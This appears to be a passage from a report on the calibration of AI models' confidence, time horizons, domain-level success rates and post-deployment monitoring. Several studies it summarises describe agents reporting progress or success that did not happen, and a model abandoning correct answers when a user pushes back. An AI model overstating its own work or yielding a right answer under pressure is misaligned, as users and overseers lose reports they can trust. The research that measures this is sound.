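All the averages were too high. Discrimination was also poor, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. Each of the three models did slightly worse when it could see the patch, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In one task, which added a dark-mode option to a web browser, the first estimate was 45% because of uncertainty about the exact name of an internal setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model saw a neat patch, but the patch failed.

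Confidence usually fell during the work, and poor progress doesn't explain the drop. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and 38 points on tasks it failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, they fell about equally on good and bad patches. Ordinary rescaling calibrated this model much better, cutting the ECE of its standard reviews to 0.01, but the AUROC was still 0.58, so the rescaled confidences were of little use for choosing which patches to check. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, as they should, though this too could be chance.

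### Forecasts from the instructions alone

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave models even less information. Three open-weight models read the description of a task, such as configuring a server by typing commands into a terminal, and estimated their chance of success before starting it. Each model then made 32 separate attempts at every task.

| Model | Overconfidence on the easier benchmark | Overconfidence on the harder benchmark |
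|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the three, was the least overconfident. The hard-easy effect appeared again, as all three were slightly more overconfident on the harder benchmark. Even GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark was no better than it would have got by always giving 73%, its success rate there, as its confidence.

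On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Perhaps both forecasts reflected how hard the task looked and did not account for each model's ability.

On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, which is a fair forecast. But when it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes.

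### Mistaking activity for progress

An agent can fix an error only if it notices it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice their errors, using eight recent models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. At each step, the model listed the task requirements it had met and those it expected to have met by the end, and gave its confidence that each list was exactly right.

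Late in the work, all eight models overestimated how much they had done, by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing had changed. One agent that was supposed to eat bread ate an eggplant instead and reported progress with 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread, took its empty hand to mean it had finished eating, and reported progress while the bread lay in view on the floor.

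When a model wrongly reported progress and left its forecast unchanged, its confidence in that forecast rose on average, though by less than after real progress. This makes errors in long jobs harder to model as independent events, because a missed error can also make the agent less likely to look for it.

The models were overconfident at every stage, but their confidence was still informative. The AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 for lists of what they would achieve, made before starting, and from 0.69 to 0.86 for lists made afterwards. Five of the eight models had a higher AUROC after the task than before. The coding reviewers showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they could not run the code, whereas a household agent can see the room it has changed. The measures also differ, since a model in the household study could be confident that it would fail part of the task.

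### When a user pushes back

Conversations have a similar problem, because each reply depends on earlier ones. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE at each turn. They asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions, then sent a message meant to persuade it to change its answer. They used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence. On three sets of questions, the ECE rose by about 20, 14 and 10 points from the first answer to the second.

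The model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than from wrong to right. It made the switch from right to wrong in about 24% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. Calibration error measured on first answers is therefore a poor guide to the answer a user gets after arguing with the model.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small probe on the model's activations to predict the measured accuracy of similar replies at each turn. The probe kept the expected calibration error below 10% at each turn. They tested only small, old models, and newer ones may be harder to talk out of a right answer.

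### Which jobs will fail, and which attempts

Agents often succeed at a job on one attempt and fail on the next, which limits how good any forecast can be. For example, two agents might each complete 70% of their jobs. If one always fails at the same 30% of jobs, a perfect forecaster could give every job a confidence of 0 or 1. If the other has a 70% chance of success on every job, the best possible forecast before a job starts is 0.7.

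Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times to tell these cases apart. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 when all runs have the same result and 0.36 when four of five succeed. Consistency was low for all the models they tested, including the newest.

Hathidara trained a small Qwen model to state, with each action, its confidence that the whole job would succeed, and used a Brier reward to score each stated confidence against the final outcome. On text-based household tasks, this training cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate.

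He also checked where the improvement in discrimination came from. Confidence may be higher in successful attempts because the job is easy, the attempt is going well, or the agent is at a different point in the job. In recorded attempts from three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, matching or beating the trained confidence in two of them. Some of the trained signal remained after he removed these effects. From the first step, the agent's confidence identified many of the jobs it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same job.

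### Do newer models do better?

Newer agents are better calibrated on average, but they haven't clearly become better at recognizing their failures. In the broadest comparison over time, by Rabanser and colleagues, agents rated their confidence after finishing each task. The first analysis covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A later version covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

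Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did especially well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, but not on GAIA, where agents browse the web and handle files to answer questions, and some of the newest models got worse there. Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports clinical audits in which two agents were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To reach the same target of 76%, people had to review 39% of one agent's cases and 30% of the other's.

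Faulty benchmarks can make agents look more overconfident than they are. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results. They found that most agents were better calibrated on this clean set than on the full one. Suppose an agent has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but a fifth of the answer keys are wrong. If its correct answers on those tasks are marked wrong, its measured accuracy is 72%, and it looks overconfident by 18 points. Coding studies could have the same problem if their tests reject patches that work, though only a great many bad tests could explain Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point gap.

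The household study tested the newest models of any of these studies, and they were still overconfident. Their AUROCs were higher than those of the older models in the coding study, but the tasks were too different for this to show progress.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how success falls as jobs get longer. To calculate it, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, it then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

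Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, b would be 2/3, and the curve would give an 86% chance of success on a one-hour task and 20% on a 128-hour task.

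*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. This fast growth is fairly robust to how the analysis is done. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

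Individual horizons are also uncertain because long tasks are scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

### Why a horizon gives no probability for one job

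A 27-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of METR's tasks that would take a person 27 hours. Its chance on a particular job of that length may not be 50%, because the curve can be right on average and wrong for every individual task, like the confidence of 0.7 for capitals and citations.

The curve can even misstate the average success rate at a given task length. With only two adjustable numbers, it can't follow every rise and dip in the data. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. It failed all the tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for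 AI than two-minute tasks. The choice of curve matters especially for high success rates. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternatives could double the 80% horizons of recent models.

The kind of work matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's tasks with data from work inside AI companies. For an 80% chance of success, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' tasks and methods differ from METR's, but a time horizon measured on one set of tasks clearly doesn't carry over unchanged to another.

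If the curve gives 80% for a two-hour programming job, that is still a reasonable first guess for a self-contained task with automatic tests, when nothing else is known about the job. The same figure could be far too high for a change to an old payment system with no tests, even if that would also take an expert two hours.

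## Sampling and calibrating by domain

A company that uses a coding agent both for small scripts with tests and for changes to an old payment system can measure the agent's success rate on each kind of work separately, instead of relying on one rate for all programming. Few companies could afford thousands of labels for each of 10,000 task types, but many could afford a few hundred for each of ten or twenty domains. They could then calculate a separate success rate for each domain, and a separate correction for the model's stated confidence.

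### Three domains and a busy April

In stratified sampling, an evaluator defines the domains, draws requests at random from each, labels the model's outputs, and calculates each domain's success rate with a margin of error. To get an overall figure, the evaluator averages the rates, weighting each by how often people make that kind of request.

The domain definitions have to work for new requests, because a user needs to know her request's domain to look up a success rate. Language models can assign requests to domains. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus each sorted 45 benchmark tasks into categories, and the majority vote determined each task's category. A model could name two categories if they fitted equally well, which would have made sense for the translator's tax spreadsheet.

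Suppose an evaluator labels 385 outputs from each of three invented domains.

| Domain | Success rate | Margin of error | Usual share of requests | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 95% | 2 points | 70% | 40% |
| Spreadsheets | 80% | 4 points | 25% | 30% |
| Tax advice | 50% | 5 points | 5% | 30% |

In a usual month, the overall success rate is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.89

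In April, it is

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.77

The overall rate falls by 12 points although the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can calculate the April figure without new labels, just by counting the requests in each domain.

As with the state capitals and citations, a single confidence of 0.89 would be calibrated only for the usual mix, while separate confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 would be calibrated in both months.

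Drawing the same number of outputs from each domain makes the estimates for rare domains more precise. If the evaluator had drawn the 1,155 outputs at random from all requests, the overall margin of error would have been about the same (1.8 points). But only about 58 outputs would have been tax advice, and the margin for that domain would have been 13 points.

Using one success rate per domain still gives every tax answer the same confidence. If the model's own confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the evaluator can keep that information by fitting a correction within the domain. Suppose tax answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, and those with 0.6 are right 30% of the time. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.3 calibrates the confidences and preserves their order. Fitting a separate temperature for each domain makes a similar correction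 with fewer labels.

Reweighting works only if the success rate within each domain stays the same. If people who ask about tax in April have more complicated returns than those who ask in November, the 50% success rate for tax will be too high for April, and counting requests will not reveal the error.

In practice, use can change a lot. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyzed logs from OpenAI's Codex, which began as a tool for programmers. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. Over the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. A success rate measured in January and weighted by that month's requests would have reflected a rather different mix of users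 and tasks from June's.

### Benchmarks, job descriptions and logs

Benchmarks are the easiest source of tasks, since they come with answers and often with software to check them. Because the answers must be checkable, benchmark designers tend to leave out work that is hard to grade. A benchmark's title can also describe its contents poorly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found that many benchmarks lacked questions at some difficulty levels for the ability they were supposed to test, and also required other abilities. For example, a model may fail a reasoning test because it lacks specialist knowledge.

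Lists of occupational tasks start from what people are paid to do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks in the O*NET catalogue were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, with at least 30 for each occupation. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average.

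Even GDPval, a large project, has few tasks for each occupation. With 30 tasks, the margin of error for a success rate can reach 18 points. The public part of GDPval has only five tasks per occupation, so one failure lowers the measured rate by 20 points. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, bringing the total to 80 occupations. The added tasks have a median length of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for the public GDPval tasks. But there are only about two tasks for each new occupation, and the sample doesn't represent the economy as a whole.

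Labeling takes the most work. Human experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, or 1,980 per model, which is roughly a year's work for one person. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading, although an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The labels record whether the model's work was at least as good as the professional's, so a model could "succeed" with a flawed report if the professional's was worse.

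GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, proprietary software or talking to colleagues. It also supplies all the context in the request, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. In a separate experiment, models did worse when they got less context. A model's success rate also depends on the instructions it is given. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

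Logs of real use have the right mix of tasks by definition, including badly worded requests. But they usually don't record whether the output was correct, and privacy limits who can read them. They also leave out tasks that people stopped giving the model because it failed, or never thought of giving it. A product's logs cover only its current users, so a hospital would learn little about its own needs from a coding tool's logs.

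The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. Better sampling can narrow this gap where it comes from testing the wrong mix of tasks. It helps little when success depends on an office's unwritten rules, unless the test includes those rules. The gap can also arise when an application accepts a model's own account of what it did. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) tested models inside three applications, including a chatbot and an automation agent, and found differences between reported success and the outcomes that outside checks observed.

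### Accuracy beyond the benchmark

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its success rate on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. If a model answers 80 of 100 spreadsheet questions correctly, 80% is its exact benchmark accuracy but a rough estimate of its generalized accuracy.

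If the model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and rerunning the test adds no information. Its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points, because a different 100 questions might have included more of the kind it fails. The evaluator can reduce this margin only by adding new questions.

At the other extreme, the model might have an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every question. Then ten attempts at each question would give a margin of about 2.5 points for both quantities. Most benchmarks are somewhere in between.

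Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, and estimates the abilities and the width of the curve from repeated attempts by several models. Generalized accuracy is then the average of p over the whole curve.

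This average can be quite different from the model's chance of success on a typical question. If a is 2 and the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. Its generalized accuracy is only about 78%, because hard questions lower p more than easy ones can raise it.

The report applies the method to 22 AI models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model gave estimates similar to ordinary averages with smaller margins of error, but it required more assumptions about the questions. Some pairs of AI models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show a difference in their generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the relevant figure for someone who wants a success rate for a domain.

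A benchmark estimate applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. An engineer can't use a precise estimate of a model's accuracy on all possible multiple-choice physics questions to learn how often it will get her calculations right. If real requests come from a different source than the evaluator's questions, a better statistical model of the benchmark won't close the gap between benchmark results and performance in use.

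### Success rates for OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its staff use coding agents and estimates the agents' success rates on real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. A researcher who relied on one overall success rate would have trusted the agents too little to watch training runs and too much to write that code.

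OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents may have improved, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

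The 79% and 25% figures suggest how much such choices could matter. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the agents would succeed on 52% overall. If monitoring rose to 80%, they would succeed on 68% without being any better at either. These mixes are invented, and the real data may have changed less. But comparing tasks of the same length doesn't rule out the effect, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task are in the same group.

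Like other logs, the domain figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A researcher who started delegating the serving code she now writes herself might see a success rate well below 25%. Some domains also contain very few tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorts agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings, and that high-level planning was still rare. The company may therefore have few results for estimating a success rate in planning.

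### Multicalibration for overlapping domains

The translator's formula is both a tax question and a spreadsheet question, so separate corrections for the two domains would give it two different confidences. Multicalibration deals with this by requiring a single confidence that is right for both groups on average. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues apply to language models, the condition for a list of groups is

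Pr(correct | confidence = p and the case is in group g) = p

for every confidence p and every group g on the list. Ordinary calibration is the special case with one group that contains everything.

Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts in two ways. In the first, they converted each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used software to cluster similar prompts. In the second, they asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge. Each question defines a group, and a prompt can belong to several. These groups are easier to understand than clusters, but answering the questions takes extra time for every new request.

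The algorithm searches for the combination of a group and a confidence level with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to larger sets of cases. It shifts the confidence of those cases by the size of the gap, then repeats the search. Suppose 1,000 answers all start with a confidence of 0.80, and the only groups on the list are "tax" and "spreadsheets".

| Kind of request | Answers | Share correct | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
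|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax only | 400 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Spreadsheets only | 500 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 100 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In step 1, the algorithm lowers the confidence of all 500 tax answers to 0.66, their average accuracy. In step 2, it raises the spreadsheet answers that are still at 0.80. The spreadsheet answers now at 0.66 are the ones that also concern tax, and step 3 lowers them to 0.50. Step 4 corrects the remaining tax answers. The translator's formula ends up with a confidence of 0.50, although nobody listed "tax spreadsheets" as a group.

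As with Roth and Tolbert's corrections, every step lowers the Brier score on the labeled data, so the process must end. It takes fewer than 4/α² steps, where α is the permitted error. The same α allows larger gaps in smaller groups. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be no more than about 4 points in a group containing half of all cases, but as large as 32 points in a group containing 1% of them.

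Small groups also cause overfitting, where the corrections follow chance patterns in the labeled data. If the sample contained only ten tax spreadsheets and five were correct, the algorithm would still set their confidence to 0.50, although the real success rate could easily be 25% or 75%. Detommaso and colleagues changed the algorithm in three ways to reduce overfitting. It now corrects larger sets, such as all tax answers with a confidence of at most 0.7. It fits an S-shaped curve to each set instead of shifting every confidence by the same amount. It also stops when the Brier score on separate labeled data no longer falls, or when the next set is too small.

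They tested the methods on six question-answering datasets with four small models. The table shows results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The middle column shows the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each topic, averaged over 16 topics such as law and medicine. The last column shows the Brier score.

| Correction | Squared gap within topics | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
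| None | 0.091 | 0.305 |
| Original multicalibration | 0.041 | 0.252 |
| One shift per confidence level, no groups | 0.032 | 0.230 |
| One S-shaped curve, no groups | 0.027 | 0.228 |
| Revised multicalibration | 0.023 | 0.225 |

Correcting the confidences with a single curve gave most of the improvement, reducing the typical gap from about 30 points to about 16. The original multicalibration algorithm did worse than both methods that ignored groups, even when judged topic by topic. The revised version beat the single curve on all 16 topics, but usually not by much. Its squared gap of 0.023 corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 points. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to chance in topics with few questions.

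Grouping questions may help more when a model's errors differ more between groups. Exam questions in law and medicine share a format and perhaps similar patterns of overconfidence, while questions about state capitals and academic citations differ from each other in both. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and repeating the comparison with current models on a stream of real requests would be useful.

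### Borrowing a correction for an unlabeled domain

When a company adds a new domain, it has prompts before labels. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) try to predict the right temperature from the prompts alone. A small network takes the language model's activations for each prompt and outputs a temperature, and they use the average over all the prompts for the whole domain. They train the network on other, labeled domains, adjusting it so that the temperatures it predicts make the language model's probabilities fit the labels.

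Shen and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects in MMLU with a Llama 2 model. They treated each subject in turn as the new domain and took the labels from the other 56.

| Correction | Labels from the new subject | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.260 |
| One temperature for all subjects | None | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | None | 0.078 |
| Temperature fitted to the subject | All | 0.062 |

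Thermometer reduced the calibration error on every subject. It also did better than a temperature fitted to labels from the new subject when fewer than thirty were available. Since it needs only one pass through the model, it slowed answers by just 0.5%. A network trained on a small Llama 2 model also improved the calibration of larger Llama 2 models.

The 57 subjects are unusually similar, since all are multiple-choice exams. BIG-bench has more varied tasks. On 23 of them, Thermometer was not clearly better than one shared temperature for the Llama model, though for Flan-T5 it was better on 20 of the 23. Shen and colleagues also tested six sets of questions with free-form answers, for which they calibrated a yes-or-no version of P(True). Thermometer cut the average ECE on these from 0.127 to 0.065, while the shared temperature cut it to 0.071. Much of the benefit on varied tasks therefore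 came from learning that the model was generally overconfident, and less came from predicting how overconfident it would be in a new domain.

Thermometer still requires defined domains because it averages over many prompts from the same task. Shen and colleagues found that using a separate temperature for each prompt worked slightly less well. If a user's request is unlike any other, there is only one prompt to average over.

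### Predicting success from what a task demands

A more ambitious approach describes every task by the abilities it requires, so that a new task can be compared with old ones even if it belongs to no existing domain. This would provide the measure of similarity needed to produce a score for an unlisted task. In the best-known version, Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for how much a question demands of a system, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover branches of knowledge.

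The other two scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. An exercise with ten simple additions takes no more skill than a single addition, but it has ten chances for a mistake. A separate measure records how easily someone could guess the answer, so that lucky guesses don't make multiple-choice questions look easier than they are.

A language model rates each question by following written instructions with examples for every level. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the resulting collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with 18 ratings for each question. An evaluator runs a new model on the collection and finds the level on each scale at which the model starts to fail. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and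 0. The system should fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system reaches only level 2.

To estimate the probability of success, the evaluator trains a predictor on the ratings and the model's successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 language models and compared it with two alternatives, one that used text embeddings and one that fine-tuned a language model to predict success. The predictor trained on ratings did better, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of training. This is some of the most direct evidence that success on an unlisted task can be predicted from other tasks.

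The left-out tasks were still public benchmarks with answers that software could grade. A wedding speech or a week's work on a payment system is further from the training data than one benchmark is from another. The predictor also needs many labeled results from the model in question. Even an accurate rating of a new task doesn't help if the task depends on something none of the scales measure.

It is unclear whether human ideas of difficulty are a good basis for the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties each level to the share of the world's population that could answer the question. If each level meant ten times fewer people, a question that one person in a hundred could answer would be at level 2, and one that only one in a thousand could answer would be at level 3. This makes levels on different scales comparable. But NIST found that difficulty labels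 from GPQA's question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. People and models clearly don't always find the same questions hard, but this doesn't refute the approach, because a single label is much cruder than 18 ratings.

Other researchers have turned the idea into tools for choosing a model. *RouteAlign* (2026) keeps a table of success rates for each ability and level of difficulty, in which each past task counts in proportion to how much it needed that ability. Suppose three coding tasks of equal difficulty have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model succeeded on the first and third. Its entry is

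(0.8 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

When an entry is empty, the system uses the nearest level of difficulty with data. An ability with no data adds nothing to the model's score. This may be sensible caution when choosing between models, but a confidence of zero would be wrong, because a model that nobody has tested on poetry isn't certain to fail at it. *Beyond Leaderboards* includes a rule against treating missing data as zero.

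*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) combines an AI agent's tested abilities with experts' opinions of how important each ability is for a job. The paper distinguishes importance from difficulty, since a cashier's arithmetic is essential but easy. An employer can use the resulting score to rank jobs by how well they suit an agent, but the score is not a probability of success until someone has compared it with labeled results.

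### What a domain average hides

The main objection to calibrating by domain is that a domain average can be wrong for every kind of request in the domain, just as 0.7 was wrong for both capitals and citations.

In the three-domain example, giving every output a confidence of 0.89 produces a Brier score of 0.098 in a typical month. Using a separate confidence for each domain lowers the score to 0.086, an improvement of about an eighth. The remaining error comes from chance and from differences within the domains. More detailed confidences could remove only the error from those differences.

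Repeated attempts at each question can separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. NIST describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the tested models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, results varied more between questions, but the models were more consistent on each one. On the logic problems, more of the variation was between attempts at the same question. Splitting the table problems into easier and harder types could therefore improve the confidences a good deal, but there is less to gain from splitting the logic problems.

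*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) gives stronger evidence for the objection. It tested how well language models estimated probabilities about cases in tables of data, with several prediction tasks for each dataset. Performance varied greatly between tasks on the same dataset, and the models' expertise in the subject didn't explain the differences. A model that predicts people's answers to some survey questions well may still do badly on another question in the same survey. The paper concludes that people should validate a model on each prediction task, which is the work that domains were meant to avoid. Asking models to rate their own skill from a description of the task was not a reliable substitute.

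For a task type with only a few labels, statisticians have a compromise between its own record and the domain's average. Suppose the model got only one of four tax spreadsheets right, but gets 80% of spreadsheets right in general. If earlier data show that task types in this domain typically differ from its average by about 12 points, the average deserves as much weight as ten labels. The estimate is then

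(8 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 0.64

With no labels for tax spreadsheets, the estimate would be 80%, and with hundreds of labels it would be close to the success rate on tax spreadsheets alone. A mixed model can make this adjustment for many task types at once. It also estimates how much success rates differ between types, which helps a user judge how far to trust the 80% for a type with no labels. The 80% is a usable first guess if the types differ by 12 points, but if they differ by 30, the user would do better to get a few labels first or have someone check the formula.

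## Monitoring performance after deployment

A success rate can go out of date even if people keep asking the same kinds of questions. The developer may replace the model, or a new budget may change the tax rules. A company that relies on an 80% success rate for spreadsheets therefore has to keep checking outputs after release.

Longer testing before deployment would not remove the need for monitoring. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, built two models that gave identical predictions on all their test data, so no score computed from those predictions, including accuracy and calibration, could distinguish them. One model also reacted to a feature that never occurred in the test data, and its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 once the feature began to occur.

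### From logged outputs to an alarm

Monitoring starts with a log of the model's outputs. Someone draws a sample from the log, people or automatic checkers label it, and software estimates the error rate from the labels. A rule sets how high the estimate must be to require action.

Gaps in the log limit what an evaluator can measure later. If the log leaves out the confidence the model gave at the time, she can measure accuracy but not calibration. If it leaves out the model version, she can't easily tell whether results got worse because the model did or because the requests got harder. An agent may also leave records on several machines, and somebody has to combine them before a reviewer can judge its work.

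The same labels can measure both accuracy and calibration. If 485 of 500 sampled outputs are correct and the model's average confidence across all 500 was 0.99, the model is overconfident by 2 points on average, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

### What 500 labels a week can detect

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and the company labels 500 random outputs a week. The margin of error is

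1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.012

or 1.2 points either way. If the error rate rises to 3%, users get half as many wrong answers again, but the expected number in the sample only goes from 10 to 15.

An alarm set at 16 or more errors will go off in just under 5% of ordinary weeks, or two or three false alarms a year. In a week when the real error rate is 3%, it goes off only 43% of the time.

The company needs about 3,000 labels a week to reduce the margin of error to half a percentage point. An alarm with a similar false-alarm rate would then catch a rise to 3% about 96% of the time. At five minutes per label, this is full-time work for six people, compared with one person for 500 labels.

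A cheaper option is to let evidence build up over several weeks with a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total. Each week the company adds the number of errors, subtracts 12.5 (halfway between 10 and 15), and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. Weeks with 14, 15, 15, 14 and 15 errors would never set off the first alarm, but the total climbs to 1.5, 4, 6.5, 8 and 10.5. With a limit of 10, the chart's false alarms come years apart, but it takes about five weeks on average to catch a rise to 3%, and users get the extra wrong answers during that time.

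Rare domains are harder to monitor. If tax advice makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 500 contains about five tax answers. Even if the model got a fifth of tax questions wrong, all five answers would be correct in about one week out of three. The company can sample by domain to get more tax answers, but then it has to label fewer other answers or pay for more labels.

### Labeling doubtful outputs more often

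Most random labels go to outputs that are fine. Importance sampling draws more of the outputs that are likely to be wrong, such as those with low confidence, and then gives each of them less weight in the estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this with stratified sampling. Their estimate of the error rate is

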